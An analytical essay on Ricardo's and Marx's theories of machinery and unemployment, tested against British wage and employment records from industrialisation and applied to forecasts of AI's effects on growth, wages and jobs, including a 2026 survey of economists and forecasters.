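Under this rule, AI adoption depends on pay as well as capability. If an AI system that can do an office job costs £30,000 a year to run, it is worth using where the salary is £50,000 but not where it is £10,000. Low pay may not delay adoption for long, however. If the running cost halves every year, it falls from £50,000 to £10,000 in 2.3 years. Cheap labour could delay the adoption of steam-driven machines for decades because their cost fell much more slowly.

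### The carpet factory and the theory of compensation

Marx said that James Mill, John Stuart Mill and several other economists believed a machine always frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. He answered with the example of a carpet factory that employs 100 people at £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends their wages on machinery.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
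| Raw materials | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Machinery | none | £1,500 |
| Wages | £3,000 | £1,500 |
| Total capital | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Workers | 100 | 50 |

The owner has no spare capital that anyone could use to hire the 50. If the machinery cost only £1,000, he would have £500 left over, enough to pay 16 workers. But a new business would also have to buy materials. If it spent as much on materials as on wages, as the carpet factory originally did, the £500 would employ only eight.

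The dismissed workers also stop buying £1,500 worth of food and other goods, so the people who produce those goods may lose their jobs too. Fortune's objection to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, that unemployed people cut their spending, is a modern version of this point.

The example is seriously incomplete because it tracks the money for only one year. If the machinery lasts ten years, it costs £150 a year and replaces £1,500 of wages, so the factory saves £1,350 in each later year. The savings go to customers through lower prices or to the owner as profit, and either can spend them. If all of that spending went on wages, it would employ 45 people. Some would go on materials and other people's profits, so it would employ fewer than 45, but it would still offset some of the lost demand for workers.

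Marx accepted that machines could create jobs elsewhere. If power looms quadruple the output of cloth, for example, cotton production has to quadruple too. But he denied that the displaced workers could rely on getting those jobs. New jobs depended on new capital, a carpet-maker who had spent years on a single operation was worth little in another trade, and young recruits competed for the same vacancies. This narrower claim still holds after the recalculation, because the 45 new jobs don't help the 50 carpet-makers if they can't do them.

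He also doubted that new industries would absorb many people. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people, about 1.2 per cent of the roughly eight million he counted as workers and employers. Domestic service employed 1.2 million, slightly more than textile factories and mines combined. Some of the new industries were very young in 1861, so these figures are weak evidence of how many jobs they would eventually provide. They are better evidence that new industries can take decades to become large employers.

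Ricardo found gradual change reassuring, but Marx did not. Marx argued that slow displacement caused chronic misery among workers who competed with the machine for years, while rapid displacement caused acute misery among many people at once. Because machines kept entering new trades, misery that was temporary in each trade could be permanent for workers as a class. Both men can be right, because slow change gives new investment time to keep average wages up but doesn't help a weaver whose trade takes 30 years to disappear.

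### Longer and harder work

Marx expected machines to lengthen the working day for the people who kept their jobs. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years produces as much as one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years, but it repays its cost in half the time. The owner wants to recover that cost quickly because a cheaper or better model may soon reduce the machine's value, even if it has little wear. A longer day also increases output without another building or more machines. Early adopters also want a longer day so they can make the most of their high profits before competitors catch up.

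Once the law limited hours, employers sought more work from each hour by running machines faster and giving each worker more of them to tend. Some of the gain needed no new equipment. In 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day at his two Preston mills from 12 hours to 11. Over about a year, the mills produced the same output at the same cost, so output per hour rose by 9 per cent. Workers earned as much as before. Marx attributed the whole gain in the weaving department, where the conditions of work had not changed, to steadier work and less wasted time.

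The owner of an expensive AI chip also wants to run it day and night before a better one appears. Whether this lengthens anyone's working day depends on how much human help the system needs. A person who has to check its output faces pressure to work longer hours, as the mill worker did, but a system that needs no help can run all night with nobody there.

Machines could also strengthen employers in disputes. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, testified that he had introduced self-acting tools in response to long strikes by engineers in 1851. He cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and raised his profits. An employer who wanted to weaken strikes might buy a machine even if it cost somewhat more than the wages it saved.

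### The reserve army of the unemployed

In a later chapter of *Capital*, Marx explains why he thinks unemployment will persist even as the economy grows. He divides capital into constant capital, which is spent on machines and materials, and variable capital, which is spent on wages. Employment depends only on variable capital, and he expects its share of the total to shrink as production becomes more mechanised. In his illustration, the ratio of constant to variable capital rises from 1:1 to 7:1, so the share spent on wages falls from a half to an eighth.

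Jobs then depend on whether total capital grows fast enough to make up for the smaller share. Starting from £100, of which £50 pays wages:

| Total capital grows to | Share that pays wages | Wage fund |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | 1/8 | £37.50 |
| £400 | 1/8 | £50 |
| £800 | 1/8 | £100 |

Capital has to quadruple just to keep the wage fund the same size. Marx expected the fund to keep growing, but more slowly than the number of people who needed work. The unemployed and half-employed formed what he called an industrial reserve army. Employers could hire from it in a boom, and its competition for jobs held down everyone else's pay. Overwork enlarged this army further, because employers who got more hours from each worker needed fewer workers.

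The adoption rule keeps the reserve army from running out. In the 1850s farm wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings a week after many labourers had left the land. According to Marx, the farmers responded by using more machinery and soon had too many workers again. Ricardo's recovery could stall in the same way if every wage rise led to more mechanisation.

This mechanism doesn't require wages to fall forever. Marx maintained that workers' situation would worsen as capital accumulated, whether their pay was high or low, because he counted insecurity, exhaustion and loss of control as well as money. This is harder to test, since the eventual rise in British real wages would refute a forecast of falling pay but not his broader claim.

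### The Fragment on Machines

*The Fragment on Machines* is a passage in the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks that Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858. In it, Marx goes further than in *Capital* and imagines an economy in which workers' direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth.

The argument starts from the labour theory of value, in which the value of goods depends on the labour time needed to make them. Owners gain by reducing that time, so they apply science and machinery to production. Output then grows much faster than the hours people work. According to *Capital*, spinning 366 pounds of cotton took 27,000 hours with a spinning wheel and 150 hours with steam-driven machinery, a 180-fold reduction. In the Fragment, the knowledge built into machines, which Marx calls the "general intellect", itself becomes a productive force, and the worker stands beside the production process as its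 "watchman and regulator".

At that point, Marx argues, labour time can no longer serve as the measure of wealth, and production based on exchange value breaks down. Capitalism would have undermined itself by trying to minimise the labour time it uses to measure wealth. If workers then took control of the surplus, society could reduce necessary work to a minimum and give everyone free time to develop their abilities, and wealth would consist of that free time.

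The passage describes an end state but gives no date for it. Automation in that state is incomplete, since direct labour remains indispensable, though subordinate. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that exchange breaks down once labour hardly matters. People who own land, computers and robots could keep trading even if nobody's labour were worth much, as they do in Restrepo's model. Without the labour theory of value, the Fragment supports a forecast that labour will become a minor source of wealth, but not that markets will collapse.

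Scholars disagree about whether Marx kept to this argument. The *Grundrisse* was first published in 1939, and from the 1960s Italian Marxists made the Fragment famous. After 1989 some of them read it as foreseeing an economy based on knowledge. Matteo Pasquinelli argues in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* that Marx seems to abandon the predicted collapse in *Capital*, and cites Michael Heinrich, who finds an implicit criticism of the Fragment there. Martin Spence also thinks that the passage departs from the main line of Marx's thought, and that its real subject is machinery and other fixed capital rather than the general intellect.

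The case for abandonment rests on what *Capital* calls relative surplus value. Suppose workers work ten hours a day and need five to produce the equivalent of their wages. If machines halve the labour needed to make the goods workers buy, two and a half hours are enough, and the employer's surplus rises from five hours to seven and a half. Labour-saving knowledge then increases profit rather than threatening it.

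*Capital* nevertheless keeps part of the older argument. Marx notes there that two workers cannot provide as much surplus labour as 24, however productive they are. If 24 people each provide one surplus hour in a 12-hour day, the total is 24 hours, which is all the time that two people work. In 1858 Marx expected this kind of contradiction to destroy the system. By 1867 he seems to have dropped that conclusion, and he argues instead that the contradiction drives employers to lengthen the working day.

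### What a task model can and cannot express

The table sorts the main claims by the stage they concern.

| Stage | Ricardo | Marx |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | Machines often wait until wages rise | Employers buy a machine if it costs less than the wages it saves |
| **Transition** | Sudden change can destroy jobs, but saving restores them | New jobs may go to other people; work gets longer or harder; unemployment keeps re-forming |
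| **End state** | Machines always need some human labour | In the Fragment, direct labour becomes a minor source of wealth |

Much of this fits a task model. Ricardo's sudden invention corresponds to a jump in the share of tasks that machines can do while the amount of capital stays fixed, and his recovery corresponds to later investment. In Korinek and Suh's version, wages can fall at first and then rise, as Ricardo expected, although output doesn't halve in the meantime. Marx weighed the growth of capital against the shrinking share of it that pays wages, and Korinek and Suh similarly weigh it against the shrinking human share of tasks.

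A task model can also represent his hand-loom weavers. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which made weaving what would now be called the bottleneck. As a result, weavers' earnings rose and more people entered the trade, until the power loom automated weaving as well.

Marx's end state is harder to translate into a task model, where a small amount of indispensable labour can be worth a great deal, as it is in Jones and Tonetti's simulations when people permanently keep a few tasks. Marx expected the watchman to be in a weak position, partly because many others could do the same job. Whether such a worker is rich or poor depends on how scarce the remaining human work is, which Marx doesn't settle in the Fragment.

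The translation omits exploitation. In a competitive task model, the wage equals what an extra worker adds, so nothing corresponds to surplus value. The 150 men who create £6,000 would earn £6,000, and their employer would buy the £4,000 machine that Marx's employer refuses. The two theories therefore differ on when employers adopt machines, as well as on fairness.

Most task models also leave out control of work, because they treat labour as a fixed quantity regardless of how hard people work or who sets the pace. An economist who applied one to Gardner's mills would record the 9 per cent rise in output per hour as higher productivity, although the workers had only worked more steadily. An employer who buys machines to defeat a strike would be equally hard to represent. Such a model could therefore forecast wages correctly and still leave out much of what Marx thought machines did to workers.

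### Ricardo and Marx applied to AI

The most formal recent application is *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026), which separates the share of work that AI could replace from the share that firms actually replace. Adoption speeds up as the cost of replacing a worker falls towards the wage, which is close to Marx's rule. Song derives separate dates for when AI becomes as cheap as workers, when it can do nearly all their work, and when firms have replaced nearly all of them. Human work shrinks only if adoption outpaces the growth of new kinds of work. If AI takes over 5 per cent of the remaining human work each year, new kinds of work must expand total work by about 5 per cent a year to keep the amount of human work steady.

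The model's most striking result is that profit disappears under full automation. With α for the share of work that AI has replaced, the profit rate is

r = e × w × (1 − α) × L / [c₀ + m × α × L + w × (1 − α) × L]

where L is the total amount of work, w the wage, e the surplus value per pound of wages, m the cost of replacing one unit of labour and c₀ the capital that firms already had. With w and e at 1, L and c₀ at 100 and m at 0.5, the profit rate is 50 per cent without AI, 29 per cent when AI does half the work and 6 per cent when it does nine-tenths. It reaches zero when AI does everything.

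This result follows from the assumption that only human labour creates new value. Any machine that replaces a worker removes a source of profit, however cheap and productive it is. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, owners of computers end up with nearly all income. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Song measures profit in a unit based on labour. Owners could have enormous quantities of goods and still have no surplus value in that sense, so zero profit in Song's model does not show how rich they would be.

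Even within Marx's framework, more machinery need not lower profits. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, notes that machinery can also raise the surplus from each remaining worker enough to offset the fall. This increase in relative surplus value could therefore delay the fall in profits, but could not prevent it once no workers were left. Song's basic version excludes this increase by holding the surplus rate constant.

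Liu mainly argues that Ricardo feared lasting unemployment more than Marx did. On this reading, Marx expected displaced workers to offer their labour so cheaply that employers would keep using it, so AI would bring insecure, badly paid work rather than mass unemployment. Liu's examples include low-paid people in developing countries who help train AI models.

Liu seems to overstate the contrast with Ricardo. Liu says Ricardo believed that industrial efficiency permanently displaces workers, but Ricardo predicts in the 1821 chapter that new savings will soon make demand for labour as great as before. The argument about cheap labour also holds only while people can live on a wage low enough to undercut the machine. If AI could do an office job for £500 a year, an unemployed clerk in London could not survive by charging £499. Unemployment or public support would then replace Marx's low-wage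 economy.

The early evidence Liu cites doesn't show which of the two is right. Software job advertisements on Indeed fell by 45 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2023, yet the US labour force grew by four million between the end of 2022 and September 2024. Technology companies were also cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, so AI probably explains only part of the fall in advertisements.

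Pasquinelli uses Marx to ask where a machine's ability comes from. He builds on an idea Marx took from Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating engines. Employers first divide a job into simple operations, and inventors then build a machine that copies this division of labor. The machine therefore contains knowledge that workers developed together but that its owner controls. Pasquinelli sees the same transfer when companies turn collective knowledge into AI.

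This account explains where the ability to automate a task comes from, which task models usually take as given. It could also support a public claim to a share of the returns, because so many people's work went into the training data. It is less useful as a forecast, because it gives no estimate of wages or adoption, and a general-purpose AI could break the pattern by learning a whole job before any employer had divided it into simple operations.

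## What happened to British wages and jobs during industrialisation

Ricardo thought that new savings would soon restore the demand for labour, while Marx thought that unemployment would keep returning as the economy grew. British wage records provide a partial test. In the best-known series, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew very slowly until the 1830s or 1840s and then rose strongly until 1900. Economic historians disagree about how slow this early growth was and whether profits grew at workers' expense.

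### Allen's evidence for Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) combined Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates of national output with Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' earnings. Robert Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers.

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +90% |
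| Real wages | +12% | +123% |

The worst years for wages were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow. Between 1860 and 1900, real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year, faster than output per worker.

Allen calculated profits as what was left of national income after wages and land rents, so any error in the figures for wages or output carries over into the profit figures. On this measure, profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, and stayed near that level until the First World War. Labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half, then recovered by 1900. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 to 20 per cent.

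### Why wages waited for investment

In Allen's model, new technology let each worker produce more, but only with more capital. The economy needed mills, machines, and houses and streets for growing towns. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2, so a shortage of capital held back the whole economy.

A simplified version without land shows the effect. Let output be

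Y = [0.4 × K^(−4) + 0.6 × (A × L)^(−4)]^(−1/4)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is how productive technology makes each of them. The exponent of −4 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. Suppose K, L and A all start at 1, and technology then improves by 10 per cent.

| | Output | Wage | Profit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| Technology improves by 10%, capital unchanged | 105 | 89 | 49% |
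| Capital also grows by 10% | 110 | 110 | 40% |

When new technology raises output, the owners of scarce capital at first gain more than the whole increase, so wages fall. Wages catch up once investors have built enough capital. In Britain, invention and investment overlapped for decades, so average wages stagnated instead of falling and then recovering.

The rise in profits also financed the investment that let wages recover. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landlords 14 per cent of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. In the 1770s, when profits and rents each made up about 22 per cent of national income, these rates imply that 7 per cent of income was saved. By the 1850s, profits had risen to 42 per cent of income and rents had fallen to 10.5 per cent, which implies savings of nearly 10 per cent. Capital was by then growing fast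 enough to keep up with technology, and wages grew with output.

Population growth prolonged the pause in wage growth because new workers also needed equipment and housing. When Allen simulated the period without population growth, the pause disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone can't explain the pause.

The model's main success is its timing. Allen fitted it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the turn in wages between those dates even though he hadn't used the date of the turn to fit it. Other historians blame the pause in wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Because the model fits without these events, they weren't needed to produce a pause, but they could still have made it worse.

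### Do other wage series remove the pause?

Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used building workers' wages and a different price index. In his later figures, real earnings rise faster than output per worker. Earlier researchers had often estimated annual earnings by multiplying a day's wage by an assumed 250 working days. To avoid this assumption, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, collected 6,800 payments to men on annual contracts. Crafts, whose output estimates Allen had used, returned to the question with newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), which gives figures for comparing the main series.

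| | Change, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen reported it | +46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | +38% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein | +12% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein's pay with Allen's price index | +18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | +46.5% |

In Allen's comparison, output grew 34 percentage points more than earnings. The gap falls to 20 points with the newer output data and Allen's own price index, and it almost disappears with Humphries and Weisdorf's income data. With Clark's series, earnings grew more than output.

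Clark's conclusion that workers gained the most also requires output to have grown more slowly than most historians think. Allen objects that Clark overestimated national income in 1801 by relying on rents from newly let property, which were higher than average rents during wartime inflation. Three estimates from around that time put national income at £204 million to £243 million, close to the £232 million that earlier historians calculated and Clark rejected. When Allen puts Clark's wage series into his own model with the standard output figures, he still finds a pause, though a milder one.

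The higher incomes that Humphries and Weisdorf find came partly from people working more days a year. By comparing annual pay with day wages, they infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during industrialisation. Someone who works 300 days instead of 250 earns 20 per cent more a year without any rise in daily pay. Their series covers only men and relies on a standard value for the food and lodging that many workers received. They still find that labour's share of income fell to its lowest point, under 60 per cent, during early industrialisation, before recovering to about 65 per cent. In their data, the decline began in the late sixteenth century, long before factories appeared.

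Crafts's most important criticism is that Allen used consumer prices to measure both living standards and labour's share. Living standards depend on the prices of what workers buy, but measuring labour's share requires the prices of what the economy produces. The two sets of prices diverged because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. If the price of cloth halves while bread costs the same, a weaver's unchanged wage is worth twice as much cloth to his employer but buys no more bread. Allen had to use consumer prices for both measurements because the better index did not yet exist. Measured against the prices of British output, wages rose by 44 per cent between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker.

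| Labour's share of national income | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Crafts | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Clark, later estimates | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Allen's later work on social classes | 57% | 57% | 55% |

The first three rows give figures for 1800, 1840 and 1860, and the last for 1798, 1846 and 1867. Allen checked his result using current prices, which avoids the problem Crafts identified, and found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that check used older estimates of national income, and Allen's later figures show almost no decline. The evidence now favours Crafts on labour's share. Profits still grew from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but most of that gain came from landlords' share.

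Crafts's figures weaken Allen's account of how Britain financed its investment. With Allen's saving rates and Crafts's shares, savings rise only from about 6 to 7 per cent of income, less than the rise in investment that Allen reports. The gap may exist because capitalists saved a growing fraction of their profits, or because Crafts's profit figures are too low.

The evidence that living standards grew slowly is stronger than the evidence that labour's share fell. On Crafts's figures, real earnings were only 14 per cent higher in 1830 than in 1770. Output per worker was 25 per cent higher, so there was little growth to share. Most of the gap between earnings and output opened after 1820, and it had narrowed considerably by 1850. That suggests earnings lagged behind output for about 30 years, half as long as in Allen's headline figures.

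### Handloom weavers and hand spinners

Losses in some trades were much larger than the national averages show. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms. The table combines the paper's figures with Crafts's number of weavers for 1850. Pay is in old pence a week, with 240 to the pound.

| | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
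|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75d | 100,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | | |

Weavers' pay fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, while their number grew by 30 per cent. Parliament's 1835 inquiry found that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820. The number of weavers fell sharply only after the mid-1830s, so employment figures in 1820 would not have revealed their loss of income.

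Few weavers could move to better work. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, when pay across the industry was about 124d a week, and no other local industry was booming. Some weavers also preferred independence at home to factory discipline. A boy who took up the trade at 15 in 1806 would have been 39 in 1830, when weavers earned less than a third of their 1806 wage.

Much of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay came too early to be explained by the power loom, although Acemoglu and Johnson largely attribute the collapse to it. In 1813 there was only one power loom for every 88 handloom weavers, and early models were hardly faster than a handloom. Judging by the industry-wide average, weavers' pay had already fallen to about 165d by 1815. Cheap yarn had drawn newcomers into the trade, which was easy to learn, and they probably drove down pay before machines did.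 The power loom then prevented a recovery, as by the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom.

Acemoglu and Johnson also suggest that the weavers' distress helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief. In August that year, troops broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester, where many weavers had grievances. The timing is consistent with their suggestion, and Ricardo had rejected a similar theoretical argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. But they acknowledge that nobody has identified the moment when he changed his mind, so the link is plausible but unproven.

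Their account treats the earlier mechanisation of spinning as fairly painless, because weaving absorbed the displaced spinners. Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* disputes this. It estimates that hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax had employed about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, most of them women. There were too few new jobs in the factory districts, and unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s. Cotton employment figures support this view, since the whole industry employed about 366,000 people in 1820, roughly half as many as had once spun by hand. A series of men's wages, such as Humphries and Weisdorf's, leaves out the income families lost when women's spinning disappeared.

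### Victorian bootmakers

Bootmaking mechanised later, and its workers fared better. In *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, the economic historian Hillary Vipond used machine learning to sort the job descriptions in about 180 million census records from 1851 to 1911 by the tasks people did. The detailed descriptions distinguish someone who makes a whole boot by hand from a factory worker who operates one machine, which the word "bootmaker" alone would not.

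Vipond found that English bootmaking lost 152,000 artisanal jobs and gained 144,000 new ones, mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. The total fell by only 8,000, but a village bootmaker would have had to move and learn different work to take one of the new jobs. Few needed to, because existing bootmakers rarely lost their jobs. The old trade shrank because young men stopped entering it.

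Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, compares this history with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The bootmakers' experience shows that a labour-saving technology can transform a trade with little loss of total employment. Amodei could still be right, because a loss of entry-level jobs also affects young people who haven't yet joined an occupation and need to find other work. The bootmakers' sons had decades of expanding employment in which to find it, whereas Amodei's warning implies that entry-level white-collar jobs could fall by about 13 per cent a year.

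At least one trade has shrunk at Amodei's rate before. Between 1834 and 1850 the number of handloom weavers fell by about 10 per cent a year. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by about 7 per cent a year. But handloom weavers were only a few per cent of British workers, whereas cognitive occupations employ most American workers.

### Ricardo and Marx against the record

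On Allen's figures, real wages in Britain rose about a quarter as much as output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Over the longer period from 1780 to 1900, output per worker rose by 177 per cent and real wages by 150 per cent. The shorter period supports the fear that machinery leaves workers behind, but the longer one suggests that they eventually share most of the gains.

Ricardo was right that saving could restore the demand for labour, but he expected this to happen soon, and according to Allen it took about 40 years. The weavers' experience shows why a recovery on average may not help the people who lost their trade.

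Allen reads Marx as predicting that labour-saving technology would keep real wages constant. The later record clearly counts against that prediction. It was already doubtful when Marx published *Capital* in 1867, because real earnings had risen by about 22 per cent between 1840 and 1860 on the series Crafts uses. Marx did not have these estimates, which historians built a century later.

The period after 1860 also fits poorly with his theory of the reserve army, in which the unemployed hold down everyone else's pay. Wages grew faster than output per worker for 40 years while firms kept mechanising. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* adds that unemployment generally remained modest, and that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. A reserve army might still have slowed wage growth, but it did not prevent it.

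Some of Marx's other claims survive, including his broader one that workers' situation would worsen whatever they were paid. The longer working year that Humphries and Weisdorf report fits his argument that machines made people work longer, although the lengthening began before the factories. He was also right that the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. The weavers' experience supports his view that slow displacement causes chronic misery, but the bootmakers' experience suggests that a trade can also shrink slowly without ruining those already in it.

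### How far the record applies to AI

The British record is useful for judging how long a transition can last and who loses from it, but less useful for predicting the speed of the next one, because the machinery spread slowly. Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam in 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his engine. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of workers. He concludes that economists looking for rapid automation that sharply reduced labour's share "must look elsewhere".

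AI could affect far more jobs at once than industrialisation did, which would make the initial shock larger. Investment could also respond faster. Britain invested about 6 to 11 per cent of its output during the pause in wage growth, mostly from domestic profits, while rich countries now save around 20 per cent and companies can raise money worldwide. A larger shock could lengthen the transition and faster investment could shorten it, so the British experience is not a good reason to expect an AI transition to last 30 or 60 years.

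Population growth is another difference. Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as in the previous 70 years. Crafts calculates that under pre-industrial conditions the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent, so even stagnant wages were a good result by earlier standards. Most rich countries now have slow-growing populations, which in Allen's model should shorten a pause in wage growth. But AI that can replace people would add to the labour supply much as population growth does, and companies can copy software far faster than a population can grow.

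Politics may also have affected wages. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained later because they had more power and because industry created new tasks for them, which became widespread only after about 1850. They expect the same two conditions to decide who gains from AI. Wages started rising while most working men still couldn't vote, so the vote can't have been necessary for the recovery to begin, though it may have helped to sustain it. Today's voters can demand unemployment insurance or a share of profits without waiting for wages to recover.

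Even with these adjustments, the British record is not a guide to full automation. In Allen's model, extra capital raises wages because people have to work with it. Once machines can do all the work, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, no amount of investment makes labour scarce again, so the pause in wage growth might never end.

In a letter of June 1821, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor." Britain's experience can't test that prediction, because in 1900 its machines still needed people to build, run and repair them.

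## Whether experts disagree about the date or about the consequences

Cunningham argued in 2025 that AI forecasters disagree more about when human-level AI will arrive than about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He said forecasters differ over how fast AI's abilities will improve, much more than over how quickly firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace human services.

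Cunningham compiled 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. The table shows 11 of them, and the other three lie between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The forecasters include the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year (points) | What AI does in the forecast |
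|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Affects 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 | Cuts labour costs by 27% on the tasks firms automate |
| ECB, for the euro area | 0.29 | Affects tasks as in Acemoglu's method |
| OECD, for the US | 0.25–0.6 | Cuts costs by 30% on the tasks it helps with |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Raises productivity roughly as computers or electricity did |
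| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| BIS | 2.5 | Raises productivity growth by 1.5 points for a decade |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Does all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 30 | Automates most tasks within about 20 years |

The two highest figures come from models in which machines take over most or all work, while the other forecasts assume that AI affects only part of it. This pattern supports Cunningham's view. But the figures of 18 and 30 per cent depend on the models' assumptions, which researchers need not believe to publish the results. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he does not expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. Some of the forecasts also rely on the same sources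 or methods. The BIS took its 1.5 points from estimates such as those of Goldman Sachs and Baily's team, and the IMF and the ECB both used Acemoglu's method.

Cunningham's explanation works less well for the forecasts below 3 points. These range from 0.07 to 2.8, a factor of 40, whereas the step from 2.8 to 30 is a factor of 11. The largest part of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and that of Baily's team comes from their assumptions about adoption, which Cunningham counts as economics.

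Some people also disagree about the economic consequences even when they assume the same AI capabilities. In *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether growth would depart from its historical rates once AI could do most cognitive work. To find out whether experts disagree more about the date or about the consequences, researchers need to ask the same people about both.

### The 2026 survey

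Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
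- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. By November 2026 the best models could finish week-long software tasks about half the time, so they had roughly met the moderate scenario's standard for task length but not for reliability. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it.

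On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 and the rapid one 14.0. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 per cent and the public gave it 18.1. Everyone then forecast the US economy both with their uncertainty about AI included and assuming each scenario. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Growth rates are averages for the five years before each date.

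| | Latest figure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
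| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The growth forecasts for 2030 fit together well. The economists' medians for the slow and moderate scenarios were 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, so weighting each scenario by its probability gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

Medians need not add up like this, but here they reproduce the overall forecast. That forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, most of which were near 2 per cent. Economists therefore expect AI to matter, but they expect far less growth than the last two rows of Cunningham's table show.

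The median economist expects growth of only 3.5 per cent even 20 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. For the same case, AI experts forecast 5.3 per cent, superforecasters 4.0 and the public 4.5. The effects on workers are larger. Labour force participation would fall by seven percentage points from its level in early 2026. It would fall by 2.8 points under slow progress, mostly because the population is ageing, so rapid progress accounts for about four points of the decline, or some ten million people.

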